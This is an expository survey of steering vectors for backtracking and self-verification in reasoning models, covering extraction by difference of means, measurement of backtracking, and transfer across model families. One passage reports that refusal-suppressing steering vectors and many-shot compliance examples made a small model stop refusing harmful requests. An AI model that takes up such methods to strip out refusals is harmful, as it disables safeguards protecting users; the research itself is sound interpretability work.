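# Steering directions for backtracking and self-verification across reasoning model families

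## Reasoning models, steering vectors and the model families compared

A steering direction is a vector in a language model's internal activations, found by comparing the activations on different passages of text. Researchers add, subtract or erase the vector while the model writes to see whether a behaviour becomes more or less frequent. In models that reason at length, much of this work concerns backtracking and self-verification. Backtracking is abandoning or reopening the current line of reasoning, often with the word "Wait". Self-verification is checking a result already reached, whether or not the check changes it. Some authors use "reflection" to cover both, along with expressions of doubt.

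Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, reported directions for backtracking and for expressing uncertainty in small models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Other developers have released reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, so outside researchers can look for similar directions in them. A match between two models proves less if they started from the same weights or learned from the same text, as some of these models did.

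### Reasoning models and their traces

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. DeepSeek-R1 separates the trace from the answer with a pair of tags. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's traces averaged 8,793 tokens on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. They ran to more than 18,000 tokens on the hardest problems, but fewer than 100 on a simple question like 1 + 1. GPT-4o, which has no separate thinking stage, averaged 711 tokens of output on the same competition problems.

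DeepSeek-AI also published a trace from R1-Zero, a sister model that learned to reason only through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful outputs. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides twice and gets x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Then it writes "Wait, wait. Wait.", returns to the original equation and starts squaring again. Nobody had given it examples of this. R1-Zero almost never used "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it often after step 8,000.

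The final DeepSeek-R1 is a less pure case because DeepSeek fine-tuned it (continued its training on chosen examples) before its reinforcement learning. The examples were thousands of traces in a first-person, conversational style, and DeepSeek favored those with reflection and verification. DeepSeek cautions that the model's vivid reasoning patterns mostly reflect the company's own engineering. A direction that makes such a model write "Wait" more often could therefore represent a writing style as much as a problem-solving step.

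### The residual stream, and what it means for a behaviour to be a direction

All the models compared below are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For every token the model carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, along with information from earlier tokens, computes something, and adds the result back in:

h(next layer) = h(this layer) + what this layer computes

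After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. In gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the residual stream has 2,880 numbers per token and passes through 36 layers in the larger model and 24 in the smaller. The stream is a convenient place to intervene because later layers work from the running total, so a change at a middle layer affects everything computed after it. Venhoff and colleagues take their activations from the stream at the output of each layer.

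A list of 2,880 numbers is a point in a 2,880-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow in that space. If d is an arrow of length one, the dot product dᵀh (the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists) measures how far the activation h extends along d.

To call backtracking a direction d is to make two claims. The first is that activations lie further along d at tokens where the model backtracks, or is about to, than at other tokens. The second is that moving activations along d causes the model to backtrack more, and moving them the opposite way causes it to backtrack less. The first claim can be true without the second. For example, a direction along which activations rise whenever the model has just printed "Wait" would separate the two groups of tokens well, but steering along it might not change the model's behavior. Steering experiments test the second, causal claim.

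### Difference of means

The usual way to find a direction is almost embarrassingly simple. Collect a set D₊ of examples that show the behaviour and a set D₋ of examples that do not, average the activations in each set, and subtract:

u = (1/|D₊|) Σ a(p) − (1/|D₋|) Σ a(q)

Here a(p) is the activation on an example p from D₊, a(q) is the activation on an example q from D₋, and |D| is the number of examples in a set D.

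In an imaginary model, the residual stream has only two numbers. The activations are (5, 6) and (3, 4) at two places where the model backtracks, and (2, 0) and (0, 2) at two ordinary places. The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), and their difference is u = (3, 4). Dividing u by its length, √(9 + 16) = 5, gives the unit direction d = (0.6, 0.8).

Often there are no matched examples without the behaviour, so Venhoff and colleagues subtract the mean over the whole dataset instead. In the toy model the overall mean is (2.5, 3), and (4, 5) − (2.5, 3) = (1.5, 2), which has the same direction as before but half the length. In general, if a fraction p of equally weighted examples shows the behaviour, this variant multiplies the vector's length by 1 − p and leaves its direction unchanged. The change in length has no effect in their procedure, because they rescale every vector to the length of the mean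 activation at its layer.

The method's weakness is that it picks up anything that differs on average between the two sets. If backtracking passages tend to come late in a trace, or mostly on hard problems, then u will also partly encode position in the trace or problem difficulty, and the formula cannot separate these from backtracking.

### Adding a direction and removing a projection

With a direction in hand, there are two common ways to use it. Additive steering adds a multiple of a steering vector v to the activation during generation:

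h′ = h + αv

A positive α should strengthen the behaviour, a negative α should weaken it, and α = 0 changes nothing. Projection removal shrinks only the part of the activation that already lies along d:

h′ = h − (1 − α) d dᵀh

The term d dᵀh is the number dᵀh multiplied by the arrow d, in other words the component of h along d. The symbol α now has a different job: it is the share of that component to keep. At α = 1 nothing changes, and at α = 0 the component disappears. (The formula needs d to have length one. With u in its place the subtraction would be 25 times too large in the toy model.)

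Let the toy model reach the activation h = (2, 1). The amount along d is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Adding v = u with α = 1 gives (5, 5), which has 7 along d. Projection removal with α = 0.5 gives (2, 1) − 0.5 × (1.2, 1.6) = (1.4, 0.2), which has 1 along d, half of what was there. For suppression, the difference between the methods shows up best across several activations:

| Activation | Amount along d | After subtracting u | Amount along d | After full removal | Amount along d |
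|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6) | 7.8 | (2, 2) | 2.8 | (0.32, −0.24) | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | (−1, −3) | −3 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | (1, −7) | −5 | (4, −3) | 0 |

Subtraction moves every activation by the same five units. This leaves the strongly backtracking activation with a large component along d and pushes an activation with no such component far to the negative side. Removal changes each activation in proportion to its component along d, so it looks like the safer tool for suppressing a behaviour. It is a poor tool for inducing one, because setting α above 1 multiplies the existing component, which has no effect when that component is zero.

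Fully removing the component along d sets it to zero, which may not be its normal level. In the toy model, ordinary activations average (1, 1), which has a component of 1.4 along d, so removal pushes the component below its usual level instead of restoring it. How much this matters in a real model depends on how far its ordinary activations are from zero along d.

The size of α matters for additive steering too. In gpt-oss and Qwen3, among others, each block of a layer rescales the stream to a standard size before using it. Adding ten times u to (2, 1) gives (32, 41), which points almost exactly along d. After rescaling, hardly any of the original activation remains, so any information it held about the problem is mostly lost. A steering vector that is too strong can therefore ruin the text without revealing much about backtracking.

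### The model families

Developers turn an ordinary language model, called the base model, into a reasoning model in two main ways. They can fine-tune it on reasoning traces generated by a larger, stronger model, which produces a distilled model, or train it directly with reinforcement learning, which produces an RL-trained model. Many models have had some of both kinds of training.

The models also differ in architecture. A dense model uses all its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them, so each token uses only a fraction of the parameters. In gpt-oss, the router picks four experts out of 128 in the larger model and four out of 32 in the smaller. Because the router chooses experts based on the residual stream, a steering vector can change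 which experts run as well as what they receive, a side effect that dense models do not have.

| Model | Base model | Training for reasoning | Size (parameters) | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | Qwen2.5-Math (1.5B, 7B); Qwen2.5 (14B, 32B) | Distillation only | 1.5B, 7B, 14B, 32B | Dense |
| R1-Distill-Llama | Llama-3.1-8B; Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Distillation only | 8B, 70B | Dense |
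| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuning and RL | 32.5B | Dense |
| Qwen3, two largest of their type | Qwen3 base models | Fine-tuning on QwQ-32B traces, then RL, in four stages | 32B; 235B (22B active) | Dense; mixture-of-experts |
| Qwen3, the other six | Qwen3 base models | Distillation from the two above | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B; 30B (3B active) | Dense; mixture-of-experts |
| Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Base | Fine-tuning, preference tuning, RL | 7B, 32B | Dense |
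| gpt-oss | None named | RL, with methods similar to those for OpenAI's o3 | 20.9B (3.6B active); 116.8B (5.1B active) | Mixture-of-experts |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5 base models | RL only | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 32B | Dense |
| DeepSeek-R1 (full) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Fine-tuning and RL in alternation | 671B (37B active) | Mixture-of-experts |

"Distilled" covers two different procedures. DeepSeek fine-tuned its six distilled models on about 800,000 samples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning traces, with no reinforcement learning. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two phases for the small Qwen3 models. The smaller model first trains on text generated by Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. It then generates its own responses, and training moves its probabilities for each token closer to the teacher's. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B are therefore distilled models, and only the 32B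 and the 235B went through the full four stages of training. This is easy to miss when a paper lists "Qwen3" next to "DeepSeek distills", which suggests that only the DeepSeek models are distilled.

### Which models are independent of which

Three of the 32-billion-parameter models in the table share a base model, Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek built R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on it, and both Qwen's *QwQ-32B* model card and the announcement by Alibaba (2025), Qwen's parent company, list it as the base for QwQ-32B. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to this base model, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

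Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning adjust the base model's existing weights. If Qwen2.5-32B already contained a direction tied to backtracking, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B could both have inherited it, and finding it in both would not count as two independent results. Agreement between those two models is therefore weaker evidence of generality than agreement between either of them and Olmo 3. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained their own base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of their own data mix. Its weights did not start from Qwen's, so a comparable direction in its residual stream would have had to form separately.

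The three siblings are also natural to compare when studying what training adds, because they share the same starting weights but learned to reason in different ways (distillation, fine-tuning plus reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning alone).

Models can be linked by shared training text as well as by shared weights. The Llama and Qwen distills have different bases but learned from the same DeepSeek samples, so a direction common to both might come from those traces. Qwen3 is similarly linked to QwQ. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes using QwQ-32B to write the candidate traces for the first stage of reasoning training, which was meant to instill basic reasoning patterns. The team filtered out wrong answers, repetition and obvious guesswork, and tried to keep this stage small. Even so, Qwen3 is a new base with some of QwQ's reasoning patterns, and the six smaller Qwen3 models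 got those patterns second-hand. A match between QwQ and Qwen3 is better evidence than a match between QwQ and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but I would not count it as a fully independent observation.

Olmo 3 is not fully independent either, because Ettinger and colleagues included thinking traces in the later part of base training and synthetic examples with long traces in the fine-tuning data. Its starting weights are more clearly independent than its style of reasoning. The developers released the data and the intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can look for a direction before and after each training stage. They can't make the full comparison for Qwen3-32B because the Qwen Team did not release its base model.

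## How backtracking is measured and what counts as transfer

Whether a direction appears to control backtracking depends partly on how researchers count backtracking. They have used several methods, which can give different results for the same few lines of text. "Transfer" can also mean either rerunning a procedure in a second model or moving a vector from the first model to the second, and the two results support different conclusions.

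### Backtracking, uncertainty and self-verification

The three behaviours often occur within a few sentences of each other, but any of them can occur alone. A model can check an answer without expressing doubt, or write "48 seems too high" and continue without checking or changing the answer. A model that recounts and gets 48 again is self-verifying without backtracking.

Venhoff and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to split each trace into passages and give each passage one of six labels. "Backtracking" means the model decides to change its approach, and "uncertainty-estimation" means it states its own uncertainty. The other four cover restating the task, deduction, recalling facts and trying out examples. None of the six describes checking a finished result, so GPT-4o has to label such a check as something else. This matters because the labels determine which activations go into each vector.

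The backtracking and uncertainty vectors had a moderate positive cosine similarity. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after both are rescaled to length one. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.) Venhoff and colleagues attribute the similarity to models expressing uncertainty before they backtrack. A judge that sometimes confused the two labels would also produce some similarity.

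Other researchers merge the behaviours from the start. *ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cuts traces at blank lines and counts a step as reflection if it contains a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". A direction built this way mixes checking with changing course. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses separate labels for rechecks that correct something, rechecks that confirm it, and rethinks.

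### One short trace under five measures

Besides judge labels, three measures recur in the work on steering:

- **Word share.** Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, divide the number of times "wait" and "hmm" appear by the number of words in the trace.
- **Doubt paragraphs.** Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, counts paragraphs whose first sentence contains one of 13 English markers, such as "Wait", "Hmm", "But" or "Let me verify". The opening paragraph does not count.
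- **Next-token probability.** Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, stop just after the model has proposed an answer and add up the probabilities of backtracking words as the next token.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule. A judge model checks for both a cue, such as "wait" or "scratch that", and a material revision, and answers "no" in uncertain cases.

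The following trace is invented. The question is how many two-digit numbers are divisible by 3 or 5.

| Paragraph | Text | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I am not sure about this one. There are 30 multiples of 3 and 18 multiples of 5, so 48 in total. | Uncertainty, then a wrong answer |
| 2 | Wait, let me recount the multiples of 5. From 10 to 95 there are 18. | A check that changes nothing |
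| 3 | Simple addition counts every multiple of 15 twice, so subtract those 6 to get 42. | Backtracking, with no marker word |
| 4 | From 10 to 30 this rule gives 10, and a direct list also has 10. | A check, with no marker word |
| 5 | 再检查一遍，没有问题。 | A check in Chinese ("checking once more, no problem") |
| 6 | The answer is 42. | Final answer |

A careful reader finds one statement of uncertainty, one case of backtracking and three checks. For the next-token measure, suppose the model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.40, "But" 0.15 and "Hmm" 0.05 after paragraph 1, for a total of 0.60, and that this total is 0.10 after paragraph 3.

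| Measure | Score | Paragraph responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with six labels | 1 backtracking passage, 1 uncertainty passage | 3 and 1 |
| Share of "wait" and "hmm" | 1 word in 72, or 1.4% | 2 |
| Doubt paragraphs | 1 | 2 |
| Cue word plus revision | 0 | None |
| Probability of a backtracking word | 0.60, then 0.10 | 1 and 3 |

(The Chinese line counts as one word because it has no spaces.) The judge and the doubt count each count one event, but not the same one. The doubt count includes a harmless recount and misses the step that fixed the answer. The probability of 0.10 after paragraph 3 suggests that the model is nearly done, but it then checks its work twice. If steering removed only the word "Wait", two of the scores would fall to zero with the reasoning unchanged.

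### How well the measures hold up

All three hard cases occur in real traces. Vitenko compares several ways of shortening one model's solution to a problem about the area of an ellipse. Left alone, the model wrote 13 doubt paragraphs. Under steering it wrote none, yet still made one geometric check without a marker word. When Vitenko instead blocked the marker words at the start of paragraphs, the count was again zero, but the model went on checking its work in Chinese. (Strong steering alone can also push a model into Chinese.)

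A count of "Wait" is largely a count of self-verification. In a sample trace from R1-Distill-Llama-8B in *ReflCtrl*, on a problem about selling duck eggs, two uses of the word change nothing. The first only introduces the next sum, 3 + 4 = 7, and the second opens a review of the whole calculation, which confirms the answer of $18. Such reviews are common. In 1,000 traces from Qwen3-1.7B, Vitenko found that the model already had the right answer before 42.6% of doubt paragraphs, and that the check left it unchanged in 97% of those cases. Only 1.8% of episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one. Most of the rest began and ended with a wrong answer, but some of those may well include real changes of method, so the figures don't measure how rare backtracking is.

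Ward and colleagues checked their keyword against GPT-4o's labels, sentence by sentence. Without steering, GPT-4o had labelled 63% of the flagged sentences as backtracking (the keyword's precision), and the keyword caught 65% of the sentences GPT-4o had labelled that way (its recall). At the highest steering strength in the comparison, precision fell to 48% and recall was 63%. Since precision is hits divided by flagged sentences and recall is hits divided by all backtracking sentences,

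backtracking sentences = flagged sentences × precision / recall

The last factor falls from 0.98 to 0.76. If steering tripled the number of flagged sentences, backtracking as labeled by GPT-4o would have risen only about 2.3-fold. So the keyword is least reliable under strong steering, which tends to produce the most striking results.

GPT-4o's labels can also be wrong. When Ward and colleagues read flagged sentences themselves, they judged about 83% to be real backtracking. In some of the disputed cases, GPT-4o had used another label, such as uncertainty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) uses a judge model to catch reflection that keywords miss, and reports that the judge also makes mistakes, particularly on long and complex responses.

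How well people and models agree depends on what they are asked to judge. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, a judge model and a human expert sorted 1,000 reflection steps and agreed on 88.7% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, where the question was whether the model had really changed course, the average kappa was 0.51 between the judge and humans and 0.42 between one human and another. Sorting steps already known to be reflection is easier than judging whether a model changed course, and people disagree enough on the harder task that there is no firm standard for testing an automatic measure.

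The next-token probability avoids some of these problems because it requires no judge and is sensitive to small effects. It is also somewhat related to what models do next. In the three models that Cheng and colleagues studied, a backtracking word followed at least half of the proposed answers that the model went on to reconsider, but about 2% or fewer of the final answers. However, the measure covers only one token at one kind of position. If the probability falls there, researchers still have to let the model continue writing to find out whether it checks less overall.

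### Four kinds of transfer

**Recipe transfer** means that the same extraction procedure, rerun in another model, produces a direction that works there. The procedure is reused, but each model gets its own vector. Yan and colleagues tested this by applying one procedure to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and QwQ-32B.

**A matching profile** is a stricter standard, which also requires the separately extracted vectors to behave alike. One comparison is relative depth, the layer where steering works best divided by the number of layers. For backtracking, Venhoff and colleagues chose layer 12 of 32 in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 17 of 28 in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 29 of 48 in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The relative depth is therefore about 60% in the two Qwen models and 38% in Llama. A second comparison is the dose response, the curve of behaviour against steering strength. Comparing these curves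 requires a common unit, so Vitenko expresses strength as a fraction of the length of the activation being steered.

The third comparison uses decoded tokens. Multiplying a vector by the model's output matrix shows which tokens the vector would promote or suppress if it went straight to the output. The negative end of one of the directions that Cheng and colleagues extracted decodes to words like "But" and "However", in English or Chinese. Two vectors that both promote "But" at the output may have little else in common.

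**Vector transfer between a base model and its descendant** means using a vector computed from one model in the other without changing it. Ward and colleagues computed a vector from the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B and added it to those of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The vector needed no conversion because the distilled model began with the base model's weights.

**Vector transfer through a fitted map** is for models without that common origin, or of different sizes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, run the same texts through models A and B and use regression to predict B's activations from A's:

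h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Here M is a matrix and b a constant vector. Adding v to A's activation changes the prediction by

(M(h_A + v) + b) − (M h_A + b) = Mv

so the vector to add in B is Mv, rescaled to a suitable length. Sadeghi and Becker studied truthfulness and sentiment, not backtracking, and fitted their maps to 12,800 neutral texts with no concept labels. A mapped vector can then work only if the general correspondence between the models happens to carry the concept across. Vitenko uses the same kind of map for reasoning, between Qwen3 models, but includes reasoning traces in the text used to fit it. Those maps have therefore seen what doubt looks like in both models, although without labels.

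### Why a raw cosine means nothing between unrelated models

Suppose the residual stream of model A has only two dimensions, and its backtracking direction is (1, 0). Model B performs the same computation in coordinates rotated by 90 degrees. Wherever A has the activation (x, y), B has (−y, x), and the weights that read and write the stream are rotated to match. The two models give identical output for every prompt, but B's backtracking direction is (0, 1), and its cosine with A's is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.

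With a turn of 60 degrees the cosine would be 0.5, and with a turn of 180 degrees it would be −1, so the cosine reflects how the axes happen to lie. A high cosine can also mislead. In a model C, (1, 0) might track whether the text is in French, and its cosine with A's backtracking direction would be 1.

A map between the two models solves this problem. Feeding both models the same text would reveal the rule (x, y) → (−y, x), which turns (1, 0) into B's direction, (0, 1).

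Fine-tuning starts with the base model's axes and adjusts them, so a cosine between vectors from models that share a base is informative. Examples are the cosine of about 0.74 that Ward and colleagues report between the vectors from the base and the distilled Llama, and any cosine between QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. A cosine between either of these Qwen models and Olmo 3 would not be informative, because there is no reason to expect models trained from separate random starting points to share axes. The cosine is undefined for some pairs, such as gpt-oss and Qwen3-1.7B, because their vectors have different sizes (2,880 and 2,048 numbers per token).

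### The controls each kind needs

| Kind of transfer | Main comparison | What else to report |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Random vectors of equal length; vectors for other behaviours from the same traces | Layer and strength chosen in each model |
| Matching profile | The profile of vectors for other behaviours | Unit of strength; how many layers were searched |
| Base to descendant | A vector extracted in the descendant itself | Effect of the same vector in the base model |
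| Fitted map | Random and other-behaviour vectors sent through the same map; a vector extracted in the target | Text used to fit the map; strength chosen for the target |

Steering with random vectors of the same size as the real vector shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. Testing only one random vector is not enough because their effects vary. At the same strength and schedule as the real vector, the effects of Vitenko's three random vectors on the number of doubt paragraphs in easy arithmetic problems ranged from an 18% drop to a 25% rise. Random noise can also make "Wait" more frequent in a distilled model, so the right baseline for promoting backtracking may be well above zero.

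Vectors for other behaviours are a harder test, because they come from real differences between passages of reasoning. Ward and colleagues found that their backtracking vector had a clearly larger effect on the share of "wait" than their vectors for deduction and for setting up the problem. Comparing against other behaviours is also important for layer profiles. Venhoff and colleagues found that the vectors for all the reasoning behaviours had their greatest causal effect in the middle layers, so backtracking vectors that peak there in two models would be weak evidence of a similarity specific to backtracking.

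The effect of a vector extracted in the target model is a natural but not strict upper limit for the effect of a transferred one. Sadeghi and Becker divide the mapped vector's effect by that of the target's own vector, and get between 0.44 and 0.93 for their two concepts. They compare the two vectors at the same side effect, defined as the average change in next-token predictions on neutral sentences, because otherwise a vector could score higher by disturbing the model more. In Qwen3-8B, Vitenko's mapped vector exceeded the limit, saving 31.9% of tokens, while a difference-of-means vector extracted in that model saved 26.7%.

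Researchers should disclose how they tuned a vector, because a wide enough search will make almost any vector look useful. Vitenko chose the strength separately for each model using held-out questions, with values from 0.75 to 1.5. This is reasonable, but it shows only that the vector works at a strength chosen for each model. Random vectors should get the same search, or the comparison will favour the real vector.

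### From "it works in both" to "they share a mechanism"

Suppose one recipe yields a working backtracking direction in models A and B. To conclude that the models share a mechanism, one needs something like the following premises:

1. The measure counts backtracking in both models.
2. In each model the recipe finds a direction for backtracking, and not for something that accompanies it.
3. If steering along a direction changes backtracking, the model uses that direction when it backtracks by itself.
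4. No very different direction would have had the same effect.
5. Directions with the same effect feed the same computation in A and B.

Keyword counts are a poor measure of backtracking if the steering vector mainly promotes a word. Models trained on similar traces share verbal habits, and a vector that makes two models write "Wait" more often would pass a keyword test in both, even if neither model's reasoning changed. Labels that separate empty checks from real revisions would reduce this risk.

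The second premise is vulnerable because any difference of means also picks up confounds such as position in the trace, and the same confound can appear in both A and B. *Reflection Steering* (2026) removes the vector's component along the average activation of reflective and ordinary steps, but claims to address only one measured source of contamination.

The most doubtful inference is from what steering does to what the model does without it. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt could have produced a given steered activation. Prompts consist of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so there are only countably many of them, and each gives a single activation at a given layer and position. Prompts can therefore reach only countably many points in a continuous space. Steering moves the activation off one of these points,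 and the probability that it lands exactly on another is zero.

The proof looks at the squared distance between the steered activation for one prompt, s, and the ordinary activation for another, s′:

g = ‖F(s′) − (F(s) + v)‖²

F(s) is the activation before the last addition of v, including any effect of steering earlier tokens. Under the assumptions of Mishra and colleagues, g is real-analytic, a kind of smooth function that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. Earlier work had shown that two different prompts almost never give the same activation, which rules out "zero everywhere". Mishra and colleagues prove the result separately for difference-of-means vectors because these depend on the same weights as the activations. They also show that if someone picks v to force a match at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next.

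The theorem rules out only exact matches, and it applies even to a shift too small to affect anything, so on its own it is a weaker objection to steering than it sounds. Steering depends more on whether the model passes through nearby states in ordinary use, which Mishra and colleagues leave open.

Their experiments are more directly relevant, but they used only three small models without long reasoning, and vectors for refusal and an "evil" persona. An algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. The prompt whose ordinary activations were closest to the steered ones was usually the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer. They also placed up to 64 examples of compliance before a harmful request. With enough examples, Llama-3.2-1B stopped refusing, as it does under steering, but its activations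 had moved further from the steered ones, so prompting and steering led to the same behaviour through different internal states.

Steering shows how later layers respond to a push along d, but it does not show that the model's activations move along d when it backtracks unaided, such as by writing "Wait". Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their results, citing Mishra and colleagues. Recordings from unsteered traces could help close it by showing whether the component along d rises before natural backtracking and stays low elsewhere. Ward and colleagues checked this in sample traces and found that their direction was active in many places and did not cleanly track backtracking.

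It is also doubtful that a behaviour has a unique steering vector. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that large sets of different interventions at a layer have indistinguishable effects on behaviour. In a toy case where later layers use only the first of two numbers, adding (3, 0) has the same effect as adding (3, 5), although the cosine between the vectors is only about 0.51.

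Cheng and colleagues found something similar in real models. They built one direction from the model's stated confidence and another from whether it went on to commit to its answer. Both directions shifted the probability of a backtracking word by similar amounts, but their average cosine was only 0.028 in the layers around the best layer for the confidence direction. If two nearly orthogonal directions can affect backtracking in one model, the directions that affect it in two different models need not be the same.

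Two models could share a direction but use it in different computations. The vector that Ward and colleagues took from base Llama induces backtracking in the distilled model but not in the base model, although both models represent that direction similarly. Support for the fifth premise would have to come from the layers after the steering point, such as evidence that corresponding components in A and B respond to steering and that disabling them blocks its effect.

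## The directions found in the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models

Venhoff and colleagues extracted their backtracking and uncertainty directions from three of DeepSeek's distilled models: R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They ran the whole procedure separately in each model, so their result is an example of recipe transfer.

### From tasks to labelled passages

The researchers read 100 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o to choose behaviours worth steering, and based their six labels on what they saw. GPT-4o then labelled the responses that five distilled models and five ordinary models in the Llama and Qwen families gave to 100 tasks.

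| Label | Share of sentences, distilled models | Share of sentences, ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 4% | 1% |
| Uncertainty | 9% | 2% |
| Example testing | 6% | 5% |
| Adding knowledge | 15% | 24% |
| Restating the task | 7% | 9% |
| Deduction | 52% | 57% |

The distilled models averaged 27.6 sentences per response and the ordinary ones 14.4. That works out to roughly one backtracking sentence per response in the distilled models and one per seven responses in the ordinary ones. Venhoff and colleagues left deduction and restating the task out of the steering tests because they are about equally common in both groups.

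To extract the directions, Venhoff and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories. Some categories are close to school mathematics, such as mathematical logic and probability, while others cover lateral thinking, causal reasoning and creative problem solving. The distilled models answered with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and each response was limited to 1,000 tokens. The earlier workshop version of the paper used 300 tasks and two distilled models.

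GPT-4o then reproduced each trace with labels inserted. In the published example, the model is solving a riddle about something that has cities but no houses, forests but no trees, and rivers but no water. The answer is a map. The model considers a city without residential buildings, writes that this doesn't fit perfectly, and continues "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities". GPT-4o labels the sentence with "Wait" as backtracking and the one before it as example testing, though the model had arguably already given up on its idea in the earlier sentence. The boundary matters because the procedure treats the token just before a labelled passage as the point of decision.

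The labelled version of the same example also contains two sentences about a deforested area that do not appear in the original response. This may only be a mistake in preparing the appendix. But if GPT-4o sometimes rewrites text while labelling it, the rewritten passages do not correspond to an exact place in the trace, so they have no activations of their own to average. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes missed behaviours or labelled them wrongly.

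### Building the vectors

For each behaviour they take activations from the token before a labelled passage and from the passage itself, up to 10 tokens. The token before it should capture the model's decision to backtrack, and the passage should capture the backtracking as it happens. They average these activations within each trace and then across traces:

ā(p) = (1/|S(p)|) Σ a(t), summed over the selected tokens t in trace p

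u = (1/|D₊|) Σ ā(p) − (mean activation over the full dataset)

S(p) is the set of selected tokens in trace p, and D₊ is the set of traces with at least one passage showing the behaviour. Averaging in two stages gives every trace in D₊ the same weight. This keeps a trace that backtracks ten times from dominating the vector, but it also gives full weight to a trace whose only "backtracking" passage was mislabelled.

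Most of the selected activations come from tokens after the model has begun to write the backtracking passage, including "Wait" itself and the words that usually follow it. The vector therefore contains some information about what backtracking text looks like, as well as whatever leads the model to produce it.

Some labelled boundaries also mark behaviour that the model would not reliably repeat from the same context. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a reasoning behaviour as a random event whose probability depends on the context. Its method regenerates the text several times from just before each boundary and keeps only the boundaries where the behaviour reliably recurs. The paper studies boundaries found by keyword, but the problem is similar for GPT-4o's labels. Greedy decoding picks "Wait" whenever it is the most likely token,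 even at a probability of 35%, when the model was more likely to write something else. Averaging the activations from many such boundaries weakens the signal relative to the noise.

The final rescaling gives u the same length as the mean activation at the layer. This makes steering strength comparable across behaviours and layers, but it also makes the steering strong. If an activation has that length and is perpendicular to u, adding u turns it by 45 degrees. Venhoff and colleagues mention no further multiplier, so their steering test has only two settings besides zero, plus u and minus u.

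### Choosing a layer by attribution patching

The averaging gives one candidate backtracking vector per layer, so there are 32 candidates in Llama-8B, 28 in Qwen-1.5B and 48 in Qwen-14B. Venhoff and colleagues choose among them by asking which would most change the model's next-token prediction.

The direct method is activation patching. One runs the model normally, runs it again with a single activation changed, and compares some measure L of the output:

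ΔL = L(with the changed activation) − L(with the original activation)

This requires a separate run for every layer at every labelled passage. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation. A single backward pass, the computation that training uses to find out how to adjust the weights, gives the slope of L with respect to the activations at all layers at once. If the change consists of adding u to the activation a, then

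ΔL ≈ uᵀ · ∂L/∂a

This is the first term of a Taylor expansion. It assumes that L keeps the same slope from a to a + u.

Venhoff and colleagues estimate the effect of adding the vector at the token before each labelled passage, then average the absolute values of these effects over all such passages in the 500 traces. They look for the layer where this score is highest. For example, if the vector is u = (3, 4) from the earlier toy model, and the slope is (0.2, 0.1) just before one backtracking passage and (−0.2, 0.05) just before another, the estimated effects are 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 and −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4. The score is then 0.7, while a plain average would be 0.3.

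The score is an absolute value, so u and −u get the same score. A high score therefore shows that the prediction is sensitive to this direction at this layer, but not whether the vector makes "Wait" more or less likely. The approximation is also least reliable for large changes such as u, which is as long as the mean activation. These limitations are acceptable because the scores are used only to pick a layer, and the steering test comes afterwards.

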